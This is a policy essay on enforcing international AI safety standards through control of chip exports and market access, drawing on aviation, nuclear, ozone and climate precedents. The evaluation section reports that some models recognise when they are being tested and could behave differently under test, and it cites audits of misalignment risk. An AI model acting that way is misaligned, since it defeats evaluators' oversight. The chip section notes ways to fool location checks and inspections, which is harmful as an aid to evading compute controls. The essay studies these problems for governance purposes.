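In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Each government passes or fails. If a government fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights as their own. These limits apply even to airlines with excellent safety records, which gives those airlines a reason to press their governments to improve.

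India failed the US aviation safety assessment in January 2014, partly because it had too few qualified inspectors. It hired more and regained its rating in April 2015. Mexico failed in May 2021 and passed again in September 2023, after amending its aviation law. Until it passed, only American airlines could add flights between the two countries.

ICAO also runs compulsory audits, but it cannot bar airlines from routes. It publishes its most serious concerns and leaves other governments to respond. In 2015 its auditors found that Thailand was not certifying airlines properly. Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai carriers, and Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December 2015 and did not restore it until 2025.

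The timing suggests that losing routes matters, because in each case the government soon fixed faults the auditors had named. This is weaker evidence than Morse's, though, because nobody knows what these governments would have done after a bad audit without a penalty. They might have fixed the faults anyway, since the FAA also sends experts to help and governments dislike being told that their planes are unsafe. A country whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States has little to fear from the FAA.

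### Nuclear trade

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, which many of the other members resent.

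Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this is weak evidence that the reward, access to civilian nuclear technology, changed what they did. Most members never had a weapons programme to give up. Others, such as West Germany and Japan, could have built weapons but had American protection. South Korea is a better test because it was pursuing a bomb when it ratified the treaty in 1975. Canada had made ratification a condition for selling it a reactor. South Korea continued its weapons effort after ratifying, and gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium only in 1976, under American pressure that put much more than reactor sales at stake.

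Members have not always complied either. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a large secret weapons programme. They had been checking only the sites Iraq declared. North Korea joined in 1985, built up its reactor and plutonium while a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members decide by consensus what they may sell and to whom. Since 1992, a buyer that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state has had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those it built itself.

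Being cut off hurt India's power industry. India had to develop its own reactors, and by the mid-2000s it was so short of uranium that they ran far below capacity. But India did not give up its weapons, and it tested more of them in 1998. In September 2008, after the United States lobbied heavily, the suppliers exempted India from the inspection rule. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing. By 2014 it had placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. It still has its weapons and has not signed the NPT.

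Supporters of the exemption could point out that inspectors can now enter reactors that had always been closed to them. But the suppliers had lowered their admission standard for a country that was large, friendly to Washington and a promising customer. Pakistan wanted the same terms and did not get them. China, which had joined the suppliers in 2004, built more reactors in Pakistan anyway, saying an earlier agreement covered them.

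The overall effect of the nuclear restrictions is hard to judge. Failures such as India and North Korea are well known, but a government that decides against a weapons programme for fear of losing its reactor fuel probably never says so. The restrictions have made weapons slower and more expensive to build, but in the known cases they rarely changed the mind of a government that badly wanted a bomb.

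### Climate

When Germany began promoting a climate club in 2021, its finance ministry had in mind one fairly close to Nordhaus's, with common carbon pricing and protection at the border. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2023 is a forum for discussing how to clean up heavy industry, with no tariff or required carbon price. Germany recruited countries in the Global South to make it more representative, and Unger counts 46 members.

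Unger finds the same pattern across existing climate clubs. They mostly raise awareness, share technical knowledge and help governments draft policies, and they try to grow. This has some value, particularly for neglected problems such as short-lived pollutants, but it is nearly the opposite of what exclusive clubs do in economic theory. A survey of 93 climate alliances, cited by Unger, found that concrete goals were rare. About 160 countries have joined a pledge to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030, but four years after its launch, few had made concrete plans and fewer still could show verified cuts.

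Selection is clearest in the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out coal power. When they joined, most members either had no coal in their energy mix or had already done much of the work of phasing it out. The alliance may therefore have changed little, even though it would look very successful if judged by its number of members.

This evidence suggests that governments, when free to choose, prefer clubs that require little of them. It doesn't show that a club with penalties would fail, because these clubs have none. As Unger says, it is hardly surprising that they don't produce the results the theory predicts when they don't follow the design it describes.

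The United States and the EU came closest to an exception. Between 2021 and 2024 they negotiated over a steel and aluminium club that would have taxed imports of steel with emissions above a threshold, but they never reached a deal. According to Unger, one difficulty was that the United States wanted to keep China out, while the EU may have hoped that the club would push China to make cleaner steel. It is hard for founders to agree on an admission standard when they disagree about whether they want the main outsider to meet it.

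The EU's carbon border levy does impose a cost on outsiders. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them, though they do not start buying the certificates that cover it until 2027. The charge is based on the price European producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Unger treats the levy as domestic EU policy, not a club. The nearest thing to membership is the exemption for countries such as Norway and Switzerland, which take part in the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it.

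The levy also gives other governments a reason to charge their own producers for carbon. If Turkey charges its steelmakers, it keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025, Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. The levy very likely played a part in Turkey's decision, since Europe is by far its largest customer. The levy's influence on China is less clear, because China had been planning the expansion for years and sells most of its steel at home. It is too early to measure any effect on emissions because the first payments are still to come.

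### What the effective cases share

The strongest evidence that exclusion changed policy comes from the FATF's list, followed by the aviation audits and the ozone bans. In all three, the penalty fell on businesses with influence at home, such as banks in listed countries, Mexican airlines and Korean electronics exporters. These businesses had a commercial reason to want their governments to comply, whether or not they cared about terrorism or the ozone layer.

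The countries that restricted access generally gave up little. Banks protect themselves from fines when they avoid a listed country, and a freeze on Mexican routes does little harm to American airlines and may help them. The members of the Montreal Protocol were phasing out CFCs anyway. Nuclear suppliers are an exception, because each refusal loses them a sale that a rival might take.

A country could also see how to regain access. Evaluators checked it against a published standard, told it what was wrong and could later confirm that it had fixed the problem. Even a non-member of the Montreal Protocol could keep trading if it met the treaty's requirements. Countries were usually offered help as well as threatened. India and China received money in the ozone case, and would probably have stayed out of the Protocol without the money. In aviation, the help was technical advice.

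All three regimes also required changes that were fairly easy to make. A government could pass a financing law or hire inspectors within a year or two, and replacing CFCs was easier than industry had predicted. This fits Nordhaus's finding that participation falls as the required carbon price rises. Giving up nuclear weapons is a far larger demand, and India went without most nuclear imports for more than thirty years rather than meet it.

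## Can access to advanced chips be the reward for meeting safety standards?

Access to advanced chips is the benefit that AI proposals most often reserve for members. Developers need thousands of these chips to train frontier AI, and only a few companies can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large data centres draw enough power to be noticed, governments can block chip sales, and the work a chip does can be measured.

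Trained models and algorithms are much harder to withhold than chips, because people can copy them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the 1990s attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption failed for this reason.

### Who makes the chips

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory. Making one takes five main steps:

| Step | Who controls it in 2026 | Home country |
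|---|---|---|
| Designing the processor | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD and Amazon | United States |
| Building the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Fabricating the processor with those machines | TSMC, for almost all advanced processors | Taiwan |
| Making the high-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |
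| Joining processor and memory in one package | TSMC, with no rival of comparable scale | Taiwan |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor or even halt production. Memory is the least concentrated manufacturing step. SK hynix had about 50% of sales in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. Nuclear exporters still have a harder job, because each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

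Memory and packaging are also convenient for a club to monitor. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four chip designers in the table used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. Nearly all the memory a club tracked would therefore be going into AI, whereas tracking every advanced processor would mean spending most of its effort on chips for phones and other products.

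Chips go out of date quickly, so a buyer cannot just stock up, and the club always has newer chips to withhold. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, more than double the 141 of its earlier H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. By November 2026 Nvidia was shipping a newer generation, Vera Rubin. The old chips still work, but a company that relies on them needs more chips, more buildings and more electricity than its competitors to do the same job.

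### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, published in July 2024, asks members to make three commitments.

Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, under a common standard aimed only at preventing global catastrophes. O'Keefe suggests first testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. If a model has none, the club would leave it to national law. If it has any, rules would govern whether and how the developer may release it. Governments would find the developers by monitoring who uses the most cloud computing.

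Members would also share the benefits of AI, and the countries that gain most would contribute most. A poorer member might choose cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, training for its experts, or cash.

Finally, members would try to keep non-members from obtaining high-risk AI systems. They would coordinate their export controls on chips, and could extend those controls to cloud computing and the trained parameters of dangerous models. They would also require developers to protect those parameters from theft.

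These commitments are meant to support one another. Benefit sharing compensates states for accepting the burden of regulation, much as the ozone fund did for India and China. But neither regulation nor benefit sharing would last if a non-member could attract developers by offering them chips and no rules, so the club also needs the export controls. Regulation also makes it less dangerous to share the technology.

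The club's central body would negotiate standards, and each government would write them into its own law. Experts from the central body would carry out inspections, and members would review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do. Powerful members would also use intelligence and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A state that still failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

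Expulsion is an awkward sanction for a safety club. The expelled state keeps the chips it has, and the inspectors presumably have to leave, so the club can no longer inspect a country it has just judged unsafe. Members would therefore have good reason to delay expulsion.

O'Keefe acknowledges that the plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own AI, or sees a national champion as vital to its security, would be much less willing to enforce the rules.

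### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes splitting monitoring and enforcement between two institutions, following the nuclear model. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards, monitor whether states comply with them, and help decide which states had not. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the newest chips to any state found not to comply.

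If a state that was refused chips comes into compliance, members can reassess it and let it buy them again, much as countries get off the Financial Action Task Force's list. Belfield expected China to start outside the arrangement, but pointed out that the American export controls of the time gave China no way to regain access by improving its safety rules. The agreement would give it one, provided that others could verify its assurances.

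Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Chipmakers and their largest customers report transfers to a registry, in which each advanced chip has its own identity number. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin.
2. A paper trail shows who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
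4. Members withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency's safeguards.

The first three phases would help with ordinary export controls, so governments could start on them without committing themselves to a club.

Belfield thinks the supplying countries would agree to the fourth because, once they regulate their own developers, they will not want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercuts them as a tax haven does. That argument looked stronger in 2024, before the Trump administration took office and, in January 2025, revoked the executive order behind the American rules that were supposed to grow into a safety standard. The United States is now in a poor position to impose requirements on its customers that it has dropped at home. As of April 2026, Ansari judged that international proposals of this kind were still conceptual or in early negotiation.

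### What inspectors could check

A club that grants access to chips as a reward for meeting safety standards has to know where the chips are and how they are used. Some methods of checking this are much closer to ready than others.

| What the club wants to know | Possible check | State of the method in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a known chip is | Time its replies, visit it, or ask the owner to send it in | Usable within about a year |
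| Who is using it | Examine customers' identities and owners | In use, but shell companies can hide a buyer |
| How much computing it has done | A secure meter on the chip | Needs years of development |
| Whether a developer ran a particular safety test | A signed record from a protected area of the chip | Not ready for large models |
| Whether secret data centres exist | Satellite images, power use, sales records, informants | Works for large sites |

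A chip's location is the easiest fact to establish. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version of this check.

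Signals in real networks travel slower than light, so any more precise estimate of a chip's location depends on assumptions about the signal's route. Someone trying to cheat could use unusually fast private cables to make a distant chip seem closer. The method also cannot locate chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

Visits can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had staged dummy servers with serial-number stickers for an inspection. As another check, Avellar and Grunewald suggest having an inspector pick a few chips at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver them to a nearby American embassy. Data centres already replace failed chips, so removing a few should not disrupt them much.

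It is much harder to tell what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner with access to the chip's low-level software could interfere with them. The H100 also has a protected area that could in principle certify that a developer ran a given safety test, without revealing the model. But that feature did not work across many chips at once, and training a frontier model takes thousands.

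Even a perfect meter could show that a company had trained a very large model, but not whether the company had looked hard for dangerous behaviour or responded sensibly to what it found. Much of any plausible admission standard concerns judgements like these, so the club would still need people to examine developers and their regulators.

Undeclared chips are a further difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control the chips they know about, by cutting off the power if necessary, and could track new ones from the factory. But Epoch AI had traced only 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and had located the data centres for only 15% of the 20.2 million. A fuller search would find more, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for around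 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, satellite detection is likely to be the first method to fail.

### Selling chips with conditions attached

Most of these plans limit which countries may buy chips. Gomes instead proposes attaching safety conditions to the chips themselves. Manufacturers would build in a tamper-resistant security module, and in return governments would let them sell the chips more widely.

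Gomes suggests three initial rules:

- The hardware keeps a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models run only on registered hardware, which makes unauthorised copies harder to use.
- Each chip confirms at regular intervals that it is complying. If it misses a check-in, it loses some of its capabilities but does not shut down immediately.

A data centre with no internet connection could use licences that expire unless someone renews them in person.

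The penalties would also increase gradually, giving the club several options before expulsion. After a first violation, the offender would have to correct the problem and accept closer monitoring. If the violations continued, it would lose its certification. Serious or repeated cases would go to an international body and could lead to export controls.

The initial rules are modest, since they mostly create records and do not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. They also would not cover chips already in use. Gomes replies that the Montreal Protocol also allowed a transition of several years. I doubt the comparison is quite fair, because an old refrigerator does little damage to the ozone layer, while enough old chips might be used to train a dangerous model.

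A government able to disable chips remotely could use that power to hurt commercial rivals or silence critics, and that risk could deter even friendly countries from buying the chips. Gomes would therefore require several governments to approve any remote shutdown.

### What a refusal costs the seller

Refusing to sell chips loses money, unlike Nordhaus's tariff, which can earn money for the countries that impose it. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. If a club cut off customers who accounted for 5% of those data centre sales, Nvidia would lose about $5.4 billion in revenue a quarter and, at its overall gross margin of 74.8%, about $4 billion in gross profit.

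Enforcing the club's rules is itself a public good, so each supplying country would rather have another one turn the customer away.

The threat to withhold chips is more believable while they are scarce, because the seller can sell them to someone else. Epoch AI found that shortages of memory and packaging were the main limit on AI chip production in 2025. Nvidia's experience with China suggests the same. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that the company forecast $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter while assuming no sales of data centre processors to China. Nvidia would doubtless earn more if it made those sales, but it was growing very fast without them.

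Advanced chips may not stay scarce. Nvidia's supply commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. If demand fell, the company could be left with chips and components it couldn't sell, and it would press Washington to reopen closed markets. The American government has already shown some willingness to bargain. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, a condition unrelated to safety.

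Safety standards might be hardest to enforce against rich and friendly customers. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that did not yet regulate frontier AI effectively. Refusing to sell them chips would be expensive and diplomatically unpleasant, and the nuclear suppliers' treatment of India suggests that the club might relax the standard instead.

Chip sellers have one advantage over nuclear suppliers, because a rival is less likely to take a sale they refuse. Nvidia's main competitors are also American and subject to the same export law, and chip designers elsewhere need TSMC and ASML. China's own chipmakers are the main exception. The supplying countries could also avoid losing sales to one another by signing a treaty that takes effect only when enough of them have ratified it, as Barrett suggested for tariffs.

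### Leaving with the chips

Club members can reimpose a tariff the day a country leaves, but chips already delivered will keep working. A state could therefore follow the rules until it had enough chips for its plans and then withdraw.

Belfield answers that the state would soon fall behind without new chips. This gives states a reason to stay, but it is less reassuring about safety. Suppose that chips double in speed every year, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a given model every year. Three years after leaving, the state has chips an eighth as fast as those its rivals are buying. But with the same chips it can now train a model that would have needed eight times as many on the day it left. It has fallen behind its rivals but become more dangerous in absolute terms. And a government that expected to build decisive AI within a year or two might not mind losing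 access to later generations of chips.

A stronger remedy is remote enforcement, in which a chip needs a regularly renewed digital licence and slows down or stops without one. In a scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal performance. This also eases the credibility problem somewhat, because the seller has already been paid by the time the club withholds a licence. But buyers would know in advance that the club could do this, and might pay less for such chips or look for others.

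Belfield also discusses multiparty control, under which a large training run could start only after several governments had approved it with their own digital keys. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers haven't decided what happens if one government doesn't respond to a request.

The club could also sell chips that communicate with each other more slowly to countries that did not qualify for ordinary chips. A state could use these for everyday AI services but not combine them to train a frontier model. However, developers are getting better at training over slow connections, which weakens the case for relying on such limits. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents and ordinary internet speeds, though those models are small by frontier standards.

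Secure licensing is also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If the work had begun in April 2026, the controls would not be widespread in the world's data centres until late 2031 at the earliest. If a state left the club before then, most of the chips it kept would be unrestricted.

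In the meantime, the club can limit what a departing member would keep. It could restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips, since a member with its own factories could keep producing chips for years after leaving. It could also keep the chips in data centres on reliable members' territory and let other members use them remotely, as some of O'Keefe's forms of benefit sharing would allow. A state that left would then lose access at once. But many governments want their own data centres, partly so that nobody can cut them off, and for them remote access would be a smaller reward for meeting the standard.

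## Can access to markets enforce a safety standard?

AI developers need customers as well as chips, and a government with a large market can turn away products from countries whose safety rules it considers too weak. In 2023 Trager and colleagues designed an international system that relies on this pressure.

### Certifying governments

The proposal would create a new body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would work with national regulators to set minimum standards for frontier AI and judge whether each state meets them. It would certify states, not companies or individual models, an approach known as jurisdictional certification. To qualify, a state would have to write the standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them.

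Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards might require each state to license three things:

- **Large models.** Before training one, a developer would tell the regulator about its data, methods and hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would then assess the risks.
- **The companies that train them.** They would need good security and a record of following the rules.
- **Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.** They would account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

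National regulators would do the inspections, partly because international inspectors inside a leading laboratory might pass its trade secrets to rivals. A state without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

Members would put pressure on uncertified states by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those states. They could also refuse to sell them chips. In the stronger version of the plan, a state must have these bans in its own law to be certified.

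The scheme covers only civilian AI, because its authors expected military agreements to take longer. This leaves a large gap, since a government could move its riskiest project into the defence ministry and remain certified. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, and that the rules that apply instead are often unpublished.

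The authors hoped that a global summit would start the process and that governments would settle the organisation's structure within six months. More than three years later, the IAIO does not exist.

### An infusion pump at the border

Suppose a company in an uncertified country makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. Its engineers used a frontier model, also trained there, to design the motor. Each pump contains a small AI model that detects blockages and connects over the internet to a larger model that suggests doses. A hospital in a member state orders a thousand pumps.

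The proposed rule would bar the pumps, because any AI involved in developing a product must come from a certified state. But a customs officer inspecting them will struggle to tell that they break the rule. A technician could find the small model on the pump's chip, but probably couldn't determine where it was trained. The dosing model never passes through customs, because the hospital uses it online. The model that helped design the motor leaves no trace. Members of the Montreal Protocol faced the same difficulty with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and their experts advised against a ban.

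Customs would therefore have to rely on paperwork. Trager and colleagues point to the chain-of-custody systems that track certified timber from the forest to the shop. The pump's manufacturer would list the models it had used, each model's developer would declare where it had trained the model, and auditors would check a sample. This could work for large companies that want to protect their reputations, but it would be much less effective against an engineer who secretly used an uncertified model on a laptop.

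The country of origin is not much help either, because a manufacturer in a certified state might have used the same uncertified model, and its pumps would arrive with their documents in order.

The ban also becomes harder to keep narrow as more engineers use AI. If nearly every manufactured product has involved some AI, a strict ban comes close to an embargo on everything an uncertified country makes. Nordhaus's tariff is simpler to enforce, because customs officers need to know only where the goods come from.

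A workable ban would probably cover AI models, online AI services and products that contain a model, but not AI used only in design. Governments could enforce much of it through cloud companies, app stores and large corporate customers, which are easier to inspect than shipping containers. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower ban is also a weaker penalty, because the pump company could replace the two models with certified ones and keep selling pumps even if its government changed nothing.

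### Who would have to agree not to enforce

Governments usually leave it to one another to punish violations. Trager and colleagues argue that making enforcement a condition of certification largely reverses this problem. Each member already has the import bans in its law. If it lets banned goods in, it risks losing its own certification, and with it the right to sell AI products to other members. Governments that wanted to stop enforcing the bans would have to change the rules jointly.

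A simple example shows when this works. Suppose that a club has ten equal members, and each gains 2 units a year from selling AI products to each of the other nine, or 18 in total. Each would also gain 5 units a year by buying from an uncertified supplier. A member that does so alone gains 5 and loses 18, so it keeps the ban. If $k$ members abandon the ban together, they can go on trading with one another and lose only their sales to the members that remain. They come out ahead if

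$$5 > 2(10 - k)$$

which requires at least eight of the ten. Organising that many governments is difficult, so the ban is likely to hold. But if the supplier's products were worth 13 units to each member, four governments would be enough. If they were worth more than 18, each member would gain by breaking the ban alone. The argument therefore works well against a minor supplier and fails against an indispensable one.

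It also assumes that the club would expel a member for failing to enforce the standard. The other members would then have to ban that country's products and lose trade themselves, so they may also fail to enforce the rules. An independent certifier makes expulsion more likely because it loses no trade by its decision, but governments would sit on its board and could still influence that decision.

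Trager and colleagues warn that a key member's departure could set off a cascade. If, in the example, that member's market accounts for 10 of the 18 units that each of the others earns, they would lose only 8 by following it out, because they could still sell to it. They would also gain the 5 units from the original supplier and would not have to ban the departing member's products. If those products are worth more than 3 units to them, they will leave as well. Trager and colleagues think the agreement might then fall back to a weaker version without compulsory enforcement, or collapse.

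Members seem unlikely to shut out the United States, whose companies make many of the leading models, because they would be taking those models away from their own hospitals, banks and programmers. When governments have faced similar choices, they have tended to change the decision about who was in breach. The EU's member states rejected a money-laundering list that named Saudi Arabia and American territories, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave India an exemption. If bans follow automatically from a failed assessment, the easiest way to avoid a painful ban is to pass the country, so compulsory enforcement could make members less honest when they certify each other.

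### A standard without a single number

A carbon price suits a club unusually well because it is a single number that a government sets directly and other countries can look up. AI safety has no comparable measure, and each likely candidate would let a government satisfy the certifier without making anyone safer.

| What the standard looks at | Question for the certifier | How a state could pass without becoming safer |
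|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Does the state license every training run above a certain size? | Ignore dangerous models just below the limit |
| **Capability tests** | Does the regulator know what each model can do? | Use old tests that miss new dangers |
| **Safety procedures** | Must developers assess risks, protect their models and report incidents? | Collect reports that nobody reads |
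| **Independent audits** | Has an outsider checked the developer's claims? | Let developers choose the auditor and decide what it sees |

Compute is the closest equivalent to a carbon price because inspectors can at least estimate it. Trager and colleagues gave $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations as an example of a licensing threshold. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much work in about a month. But compute measures the size of a training run rather than its danger, and the threshold has to keep falling as better algorithms reduce the compute a given model needs.

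To know how fast, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best algorithms are, which leading companies want to keep secret. A regulator can partly get around this by estimating the efficiency without seeing the algorithm, if it knows how much compute went into a model and how well the model scores on standard tests.

Capability tests measure more directly what matters, such as whether a model can help someone plan a terrorist attack. But a test shows only what a model did on that occasion, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaved differently under test would be difficult to certify. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that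 the company's models may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

Safety procedures are easier to check, because a law either requires them or it doesn't. But a developer can follow every procedure and still produce an unsafe model. In a letter of 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) told Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, that there are "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The institute also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have decades of evidence about which maintenance rules prevent crashes.

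The evaluation group METR carried out two independent audits of Anthropic in late 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

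A certificate based on that judgement would be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrived. The audit also fell short of what a trade ban would require. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. After seeing examples missing from the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a foreign government working from published documents would have been too optimistic.

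The November audit had much better access, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic uses. So even well-informed assessors can be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. This uncertainty is tolerable in a published review, but it would be much less so if billions of dollars of exports depended on the answer and the exporting country could find a reputable expert to disagree.

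Assessors can evidently say something useful about today's models, but they cannot yet measure safety precisely enough to compare countries. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools. For now, the most practical standard would probably concern what governments do. A certifier could ask whether a regulator can demand access to a model, has enough qualified staff, and can stop a dangerous project. Aviation auditors ask very similar questions.

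Even this would be demanding. Britain has one of the best-known AI testing institutes in the world, but according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the country still lacks, among other things, statutory powers to obtain access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. Common standards may be getting closer, at least on paper. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the institute will give details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

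A long list of requirements also gives governments more to argue about than a single carbon price does. A powerful country that fails one requirement can ask the certifier to let its performance on another make up for it, and the certifier will often have a defensible reason to agree.

### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally have to treat similar products from all other members alike. A member that bans an infusion pump because it comes from an uncertified country, but allows an identical pump from a certified one, needs an exception to this rule.

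In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the bans would probably qualify for exceptions under trade law. The main trade agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as the restriction isn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. They also let a government take action it considers necessary for its "essential security interests". A separate agreement on technical regulations encourages countries to base their rules on international standards, which the IAIO could supply. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law applies to AI, but they note that this is uncertain.

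Under the health and safety exception, a WTO panel might apply a four-part necessity test. It would consider:

1. how important the public interest is;
2. how much the ban contributes to protecting it;
3. how severely the ban restricts trade;
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

The paper expresses confidence about the first part and argues that the bans would pass overall, as long as they reduce the risks from AI. It is doubtful that banning the pump would do so, because keeping it out does little for safety if customs misses most similar products. An obvious alternative is to test the pump and the models it uses.

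An earlier dispute suggests this could be a serious problem for a scheme that judges only countries. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the ban but ruled against the way the United States applied it, partly because it kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets in uncertified countries. The United States then made its rules more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted them. An AI club could likewise admit products from any company that proved it met the standard. That would make the club's ban easier to defend in law, but a company that could qualify on its own would have less reason to press its government to regulate.

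The security exception has limits, though it looks more generous. The part most likely to apply covers actions taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could judge for itself whether such an emergency existed. A ban on pumps from a friendly country with a weak AI regulator might not qualify.

It is unclear how much WTO rules would restrain a club. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 for lack of judges, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. In practice, the greater danger is probably that an excluded country would consider the ban illegal and retaliate.

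Nordhaus would instead change the law to permit his tariffs, which cover even goods unrelated to carbon. This would be very hard, because every WTO member must accept an amendment to the basic rule of equal treatment, including the countries the tariffs are aimed at. Under existing law, a club could more easily justify a ban limited to risky AI than a penalty on all goods, but customs officials would find the ban much harder to apply.

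### The European Union's version

The nearest existing case is the EU's AI Act. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), all these developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

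The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents.

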